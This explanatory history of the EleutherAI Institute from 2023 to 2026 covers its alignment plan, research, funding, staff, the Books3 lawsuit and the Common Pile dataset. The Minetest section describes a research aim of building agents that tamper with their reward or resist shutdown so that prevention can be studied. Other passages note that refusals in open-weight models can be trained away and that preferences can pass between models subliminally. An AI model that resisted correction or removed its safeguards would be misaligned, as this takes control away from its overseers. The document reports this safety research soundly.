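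Biderman mentioned the paper online as an example of EleutherAI's work in response to Habryka's story about the refused grant. Another commenter was surprised, having thought that people at Apollo, a safety organisation, had done most of the work and EleutherAI had only provided compute. Biderman replied that Cunningham had opened a thread on EleutherAI's server in June 2023 and the work had moved there. Three of the five authors had chosen to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, which it allows volunteers on its projects to do. The commenter agreed that this was reasonable to mention.

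Based on Biderman's reply, EleutherAI deserves some credit for the project, but less than for Pythia or the quirky models. It hosted the project and provided computing time, but there is no sign that its paid staff led the research. The case shows that the open server still attracted good projects after the group became an institute.

The institute's staff later worked on sparse autoencoders themselves. Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Belrose wrote the 2025 paper "Transcoders beat sparse autoencoders for interpretability", which *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites. A transcoder is a related tool that learns to imitate what part of a model does rather than rebuild its hidden state.

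### The alignment plan of 2023

Huebner, the new head of alignment, published a research plan, *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, on 3 May 2023. It called the field too immature for a fixed strategy and said the group would change direction as it learned more. EleutherAI would take on projects that volunteers cared about and that others were neglecting or were less able to do. Evidently influenced by the old accusation that it did capabilities research, the group also promised to check that no project, even one meant to help alignment, would make an AI catastrophe more likely overall.

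The plan's main commitment outside interpretability was Alignment-Minetest. The project would use Minetest, an open-source game similar to Minecraft, to safely study how AI agents might seize control of their reward or resist correction. In textbook reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn rewards, which come from outside, where the agent can't tamper with them. But a real system is part of the same world as its reward signal and its off switch, so a capable agent might interfere with either. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* said the long-term goal was to produce agents that don't let their operators update them or shut them down, then find ways to prevent this.

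By July 2023, Huebner and four colleagues had built the software and trained one agent to chop wood. EleutherAI reported that standard training failed until the team made the agent dig constantly and rewarded it for getting near trees. The trained agent turned towards trees even at night, when the contrast between trees and background was reversed, which ruled out the explanation that it was following dark patches. The team found a neuron that responded to trees but could not fully explain how even this small network worked.

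The agent never had a chance to tamper with its reward or resist shutdown. The team still needed to record human players and train more sophisticated agents before it could study those problems, and it doesn't seem to have published any results from that stage. According to an online index, EleutherAI's code for analysing the agent, *minetest-interpretabilty-notebook* (2023), had not changed as of March 2025 since 7 July 2023, the day before EleutherAI published its account of the agent. The project has probably ended. The lack of changes is weak evidence, since the notebook only accompanied a blog post, but the institute's newer description of its work also leaves out the project, which EleutherAI's *Alignment*, an older page still online in September 2026, listed as current.

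EleutherAI also no longer has a head of alignment. Huebner was still writing for the institute's blog in October 2024, when *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* (Bejan and Huebner, 2024) discussed how outsiders might check the data used to train a model. EleutherAI's *Staff* page now lists neither Huebner nor anyone else with that title, and Belrose's interpretability team is now responsible for safety research. It is unclear when Huebner left or whether the institute looked for a replacement.

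The institute carried out the parts of the plan that involved looking inside language models, but the work on agents lapsed. There is also little sign of sustained work on the more theoretical ideas, such as explaining why learning systems work when their basic assumptions are false. This isn't surprising, because EleutherAI had models, compute and people who knew how to use both, while Minetest required it to build almost everything from scratch. The plan allowed for changes of direction, but the institute had presented alignment as one of its three main subjects, with its own leader, and that arrangement did not last.

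### Safer open-weight models

In its later safety work, the institute returned to training language models from scratch, which it was good at. This work also addressed the strongest complaint about open-weight models, that nobody can control them after release.

Most safeguards train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests or filter out those requests before they reach it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post argued that such measures are fragile and could plausibly work only when users reach the model through a service the developer monitors. Someone who has downloaded a model can remove the filters and train it to stop refusing.

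*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether removing text on certain dangerous topics before training would keep a model from learning the material. The researchers found that this filtering reduced the model's ability to give harmful information while leaving its general performance intact. In their experiments, the protection also survived attempts to undo it by further training. This makes filtering better suited to open-weight models than refusals, which anyone can train away.

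Filtering is not a complete safeguard. A model can still use information it never learned if a user supplies it, and a determined attacker with enough data could try to teach the model what the filter removed. Filtering also can't help with models that are already public. EleutherAI invited others to look for situations where the protection was weaker than its experiments suggested, and noted that the field had no standard tests for this kind of resistance. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identified 16 unsolved problems. Kyle O'Brien had also co-authored Pythia.

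Still, this was probably the institute's most important safety research, because it offered a way to make open release less dangerous instead of only arguing that the benefits were worth the risk. It also justified Hallahan's promise that EleutherAI would keep training models when it had a research reason, since testing this idea requires training models on different data. The Minetester team had speculated in 2023 that developers would have to build alignment in from the start, and data filtering comes close to doing that.

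A more recent study in EleutherAI's *Research Notes* examines subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a preference from another model's outputs even when those outputs don't appear to mention it. The effect persisted when the two models differed in size, design and training data. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects could therefore miss a harmful tendency that passes between models through harmless-looking text. Filtering may work better for keeping out knowledge than for keeping out bad behaviour.

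EleutherAI says on its website that it is also studying deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and evaluation awareness (a model recognising that it is being tested), but it gives no results for these subjects. Its interpretability team has three named members, who also work on training dynamics and open-weight safety.

Partners and volunteers make up for some of this. In 2026, participants in the institute's summer research programme tested whether a method for describing a model's internal state in words gives stable answers when researchers repeat the training or reword the text. The institute also runs the Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, which shared the credit for the tuned lens. Its name suggests that the accelerator aims to get more groups working on safeguards like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, though EleutherAI's description does not include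 the number of projects supported or their findings.

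## Money, staff and openness, 2023 to 2026

EleutherAI became an institute mainly so that people could do research for a living instead of after work. In a 2023 post quoted by The NonProfit Times, its leaders wrote that cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors". The institute has since built up a paid staff of about fifteen, but it still relies heavily on unpaid contributors and can't match what companies offer its employees.

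### A budget of under $3 million

The US tax authority recognised the institute as a tax-exempt charity in November 2023, eight months after the announcement. In February 2025, the Chronicle of Philanthropy put its annual budget at under $3 million. *Eleutherai Institute*, an undated profile by Holdings, a company that sells accounting services to nonprofits, lists revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000. If the institute spends roughly what it takes in, those assets would cover less than four months of spending.

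Most of the institute's money probably goes to staff. Its 15 employees cost about $1.95 million in 2024, based on the average of $130,000 each in its tax filing for that year. With a budget of under $3 million, that leaves about $1 million at most for everything else, which wouldn't cover much computing if the institute had to rent all its hardware.

Some of its compute has come from the US government. In a statement to a Senate forum in late 2023, Biderman wrote that EleutherAI, LAION and the Canadian institute Mila shared the only major grant for research to advance AI on the government's largest supercomputer. EleutherAI had also taught staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory about language models and helped them get model training working on the lab's Summit and Frontier machines.

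Open Philanthropy recommended a cash grant of $2,642,273 over four years for Belrose to study interpretability and hire other researchers. Spread evenly, that is about $660,000 a year, which is more than a fifth of the 2025 budget and would pay for five people at the 2024 average. The interpretability team, the institute's main safety team, has three people, so it may depend largely on this one funder and on Belrose staying. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant doesn't give a start date, so it is unclear when the institute will have to replace the money.

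The grant resembles the Long-Term Future Fund's reported offer, years earlier, to pay for alignment research by some members but not for EleutherAI as a whole. Becoming a nonprofit gave safety funders an organisation that could receive a grant and employ the people they wanted to fund, though it didn't necessarily persuade them that everything EleutherAI did was worth supporting.

To keep the institute's charitable status, Biderman turned down an offer to raise $100 million, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy calculated was more than 30 times its annual budget. She told the newspaper that the field needed experts without "a vested financial interest in its commercial success". By her account, the institute's budget is small partly by choice, though the $100 million had not yet been raised.

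### Fewer companies among the donors

Five of the six founding donors were companies. In February 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy named four backers. Two were philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, which eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar set up. The other two, Hugging Face and Stability AI, were founding donors. The newspaper didn't mention the other founding donors, CoreWeave, Lambda Labs, Canva and Nat Friedman. They may have stopped giving, or the list may have covered only grants, not donated hardware.

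This mix makes Biderman's old argument that several sponsors are safer than one more convincing, because a foundation worried about the dangers of AI and a company that distributes open models want different things from the institute. But the foundations aren't entirely separate from the industry. Omidyar Network bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024, with the stated aim of holding the company to its ethical commitments.

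Stability AI was the least financially secure of the original donors. Mathews and Garfinkle (2024), in *Inside the $1 billion love affair between Stability AI’s ‘complicated’ founder*, reported that it had fallen behind on its payments to AWS and caught up only after investors put in $101 million in September 2022. The computing time that Stability donated to EleutherAI was on a cluster run by AWS. By mid-2023 Stability's cash was shrinking again as its computing costs rose. Coatue, one of its main investors, called for Mostaque to step down that October, and he resigned in March 2024.

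None of this seems to have ended Stability's support, since the Chronicle still listed the company as a backer eleven months after the resignation. The listing doesn't show how much Stability was giving by then, and it may have referred to an older grant. The institute had found other donors by this time and depended less on Stability than in 2022, when it called the company's help critical.

Like Mostaque, Raffel had a link to a donor: he listed Hugging Face among his affiliations on a 2025 paper. Of the three voting board members in the 2024 filing, only Biderman had no known past or present tie to a donor. The institute could still count two of the three as independent, because US tax forms disregard ties to donors and define independence mainly by whether the charity pays a board member or does business with them. It is unclear whether the board has changed since.

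### Who works there now

EleutherAI reports on its website that it has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators. The group probably hasn't shrunk since 2023, when it had "over twenty" full-time contributors, because that figure counted regular contributors with full-time research jobs, whoever employed them. Adding the volunteers and collaborators to the current staff gives about 27 people, which is a fairer comparison, though many of them may not work full-time. The institute's own payroll has almost certainly grown since 2023.

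The Chronicle's figure of "hundreds of volunteer researchers" must rest on a much looser definition, perhaps anyone who has helped with a project.

EleutherAI's staff page lists 13 people, including Biderman, her assistant, and Aviya Skowron, who runs policy and ethics. Of the other ten, seven are on the team responsible for datasets, model training and evaluation software, and only three are on the interpretability team, even though the institute presented interpretability and alignment as its new priorities in 2023. The two kinds of work overlap, since Pythia was both a set of models and a tool for studying learning dynamics.

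Like Huebner, Purohit is missing from that page, so Biderman is the only one of the three original leaders still on it. Quentin Anthony's post, head of high-performance computing, is the closest current one to Purohit's, but the page lists only Biderman under "Leadership". She is also on the board, speaks for the institute in public and answers funders' questions. The collective nearly collapsed when several leaders left at once, and the institute might have a similar problem if she left.

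Companies have hired away EleutherAI's employees despite the salaries it pays. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that employees had tripled or quadrupled their pay by moving to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. EleutherAI could not plausibly close that gap with raises, because paying fifteen employees three times the 2024 average would cost $5.85 million a year, about twice its whole budget.

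Other nonprofits have the same difficulty. Ted Schmitt of the Allen Institute for AI, a much better-funded research nonprofit, told the newspaper that the institute's engineers could almost certainly earn more at Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Schmitt said they stay partly because they care about the work, but "that only goes so far". In 2022 EleutherAI was competing with those companies while paying nothing. It can now at least offer a living to people who would accept less than a company pays.

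### An open server with a summer school

EleutherAI has kept its promise not to close the Discord server. It still coordinates its projects there and says it makes little distinction between employees, volunteers and researchers from other institutions. But it asks people who come to learn about AI research to mostly watch. The tone is a little less welcoming than in 2022, when Phang and colleagues described a community in which anyone could contribute at every stage, though it was also hard for beginners to join in then.

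The Summer of Open AI Research is meant to help those beginners. It grew out of a chat in the server's off-topic channel about the many newcomers who wanted to contribute but had no obvious way to start. In a retrospective published on 18 May 2026, EleutherAI said it had organised the first edition, in August 2025, at short notice and with no budget. The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500.

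The organisers accepted 142 people for 12 projects proposed by researchers from EleutherAI, the AI company Cohere, the safety organisation Apart and elsewhere. Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants, about 70%, were still active at the end. This is a good result given how often the collective's volunteers had drifted away, although a short programme with mentors is much easier to finish than an open-ended project. EleutherAI expected to keep a smaller share of participants in 2026.

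The programme led to at least four workshop papers, which were the first publication for most of the participants involved. The papers were on piano music, audio compression, the spatial reasoning of models that process images, and a way to reduce false statements by language models. Only the last has much to do with the institute's safety agenda, so the programme is better evidence that EleutherAI can train researchers than that it can direct volunteers towards alignment.

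EleutherAI's *Summer of Open AI Research* describes the 2026 edition as a five-week online programme open to any applicant. ("Open AI" here doesn't refer to the company.) The projects focus more on interpretability and safety than before. Gonçalo Paulo, one of the institute's three interpretability researchers, mentored at least four of them. Most of the other mentors came from universities and outside groups.

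Some projects require 20 to 30 hours a week. Participants get mentoring and credit on any publication, but the programme doesn't advertise pay. The institute therefore still involves unpaid researchers, though it no longer relies on unpaid people to keep itself running. Past participants said the experience had helped them find jobs or places on other fellowships. The collective also trained people who then went elsewhere, but participants in this programme are meant to move on.

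The institute shares its tools as well as its server. The Chronicle reported that even government agencies rely on its model-training software. Its Evaluation Harness runs language models through standard tests, and EleutherAI calls it the standard tool for measuring open models. In her Senate statement, Biderman explained that such software is needed because papers sometimes report different scores for the same model on the same test. This can happen if, say, one team shows the model solved examples first and another doesn't. Shared code makes such differences easier to find and remove.

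In 2025 EleutherAI announced the EvalEval Coalition, an AI evaluation group it founded with Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh. Maintaining testing tools suits an organisation with permanent staff, because volunteers may enjoy writing a tool but lose interest in keeping it working.

### The lawsuit over Books3

Openness was more of a liability with the Pile. About an eighth of the dataset was Books3, a collection of books from a piracy website. In July 2023, the Danish anti-piracy group Rights Alliance forced Books3 offline with takedown notices, though copies continued to circulate.

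Later that year, former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee and a group of religious authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and the EleutherAI Institute. According to the summary of the complaint in Knowing Machines' *Huckabee v. Meta*, the plaintiffs argued that the companies' models could not work without Books3 and were therefore unlawful derivatives of their books. They also argued that all of the models' output infringed their copyright, but did not identify who had directly infringed it.

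These arguments fit the companies better than the institute, which had supplied a dataset but had not sold a product trained on it. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, the authors dropped their claims against EleutherAI without prejudice, so they could sue again. They agreed to move the claims against Meta and Microsoft to California and continued the original case against Bloomberg alone. Their reason for dropping the claims against EleutherAI is unclear, but a small charity would have had little money to pay damages. The dismissal did not settle whether EleutherAI had been allowed to distribute the books.

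In its 2025 blog post *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI argued that dozens of lawsuits like this one had barely changed how companies collect training data but had made them much more secretive about it. Researchers at some companies had told EleutherAI that lawsuits were the reason they couldn't publish their work on data. A company that publishes a list of its training data gives potential plaintiffs the evidence they need. In this case, the authors could see that their books were in EleutherAI's data because EleutherAI had published its list.

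### What Biderman asked the Senate for

Biderman made a similar argument to the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings at which senators heard from people in the field. She wrote that the most important point in her statement was the need for clearer law on copyright and AI training. She added that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but felt legally unable to. She asked that any new rule protect access to training data for researchers and auditors as well as for companies.

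She also asked for more public money for compute, through the Department of Energy and the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers shared access to hardware. She wrote that no American university had trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. To illustrate the drawbacks of private research, she cited Minerva, a Google model for mathematics that mathematicians weren't allowed to use. EleutherAI and its collaborators had just released their own models as an alternative.

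EleutherAI stood to gain from both requests, since it depended on donated compute and it distributed training data. The requests could still be right, and the group's experience made it an obvious one to ask. Her argument about safety is weaker. She wrote that safeguards on commercial models were better at making them look safe than at making them safe, and that people got around them easily. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards altogether, a problem the institute later worked on in *Deep Ignorance*.

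### The Common Pile

In June 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released a successor to the Pile that avoided the copyright problem as far as they could. The Common Pile took two years and holds about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, old books and British parliamentary debates. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) describes how they built and tested it. Nine of the paper's 27 authors listed EleutherAI as an affiliation, and the three lead authors, including Raffel, were at the University of Toronto, so it was more of a joint project than the original Pile.

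The team accepted text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions. Finding out which licence really applied was harder, because people often repost copyrighted work under an open licence they have no right to grant. The team therefore used only sources where it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence, and rejected several existing collections on those grounds. It also left out text written by language models, since nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed work can produce openly licensed text.

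Much of the checking was manual. For web pages, the team searched 52 snapshots of a large public crawl for Creative Commons notices. A notice might apply to only one photograph on a page, so people checked the 1,000 websites that contributed the most text and kept those that put everything under such a licence. For YouTube, the team picked more than 2,000 channels that published original, openly licensed speech, and transcribed over 1.1 million videos.

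Kandpal and colleagues acknowledged that some mislabelled text had probably slipped through anyway. A government report in the public domain may also quote a copyrighted book. An author who chose an open licence years ago may not have expected an AI company to use the work. Many of these licences require credit to the author. This is easy to give when sharing the text but not when a model draws on it, because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's answer to the documents that influenced it.

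To test the quality of the text, the team trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on different datasets, using 28 billion tokens of each. A cleaned and rebalanced version of the Common Pile beat three other collections of openly licensed text on every test, and beat the original Pile on all but two. FineWeb, a much larger collection of unlicensed web text, was best on most tests. The Common Pile won on tests of academic knowledge but did worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because it contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sport.

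The team then trained two models with 7 billion parameters, called Comma. The first, trained on one trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training length, such as Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests and did especially well at programming. The second, trained on two trillion, was competitive with Llama 2. (For these tests the team followed OLMES, another evaluation standard, so the Harness is not the only one EleutherAI's researchers use.)

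EleutherAI called the common belief that unlicensed text drives performance "unjustified". It attributed FineWeb's lead to the size of the pool it was drawn from, which allowed its makers to keep only the best pages. But unlicensed text has that advantage because there is much more of it. The second Comma model already had to go through the first one's training data about twice, with some sources repeated as many as 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model of similar size from 2025, was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

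The experiments therefore show that openly licensed text is good enough for a useful small model and for much scientific work, including the kind of research Pythia was built for, but not that a company could train a leading model on it. EleutherAI called the release version 0.1 because it hoped to add more, starting with better scans of old library books.
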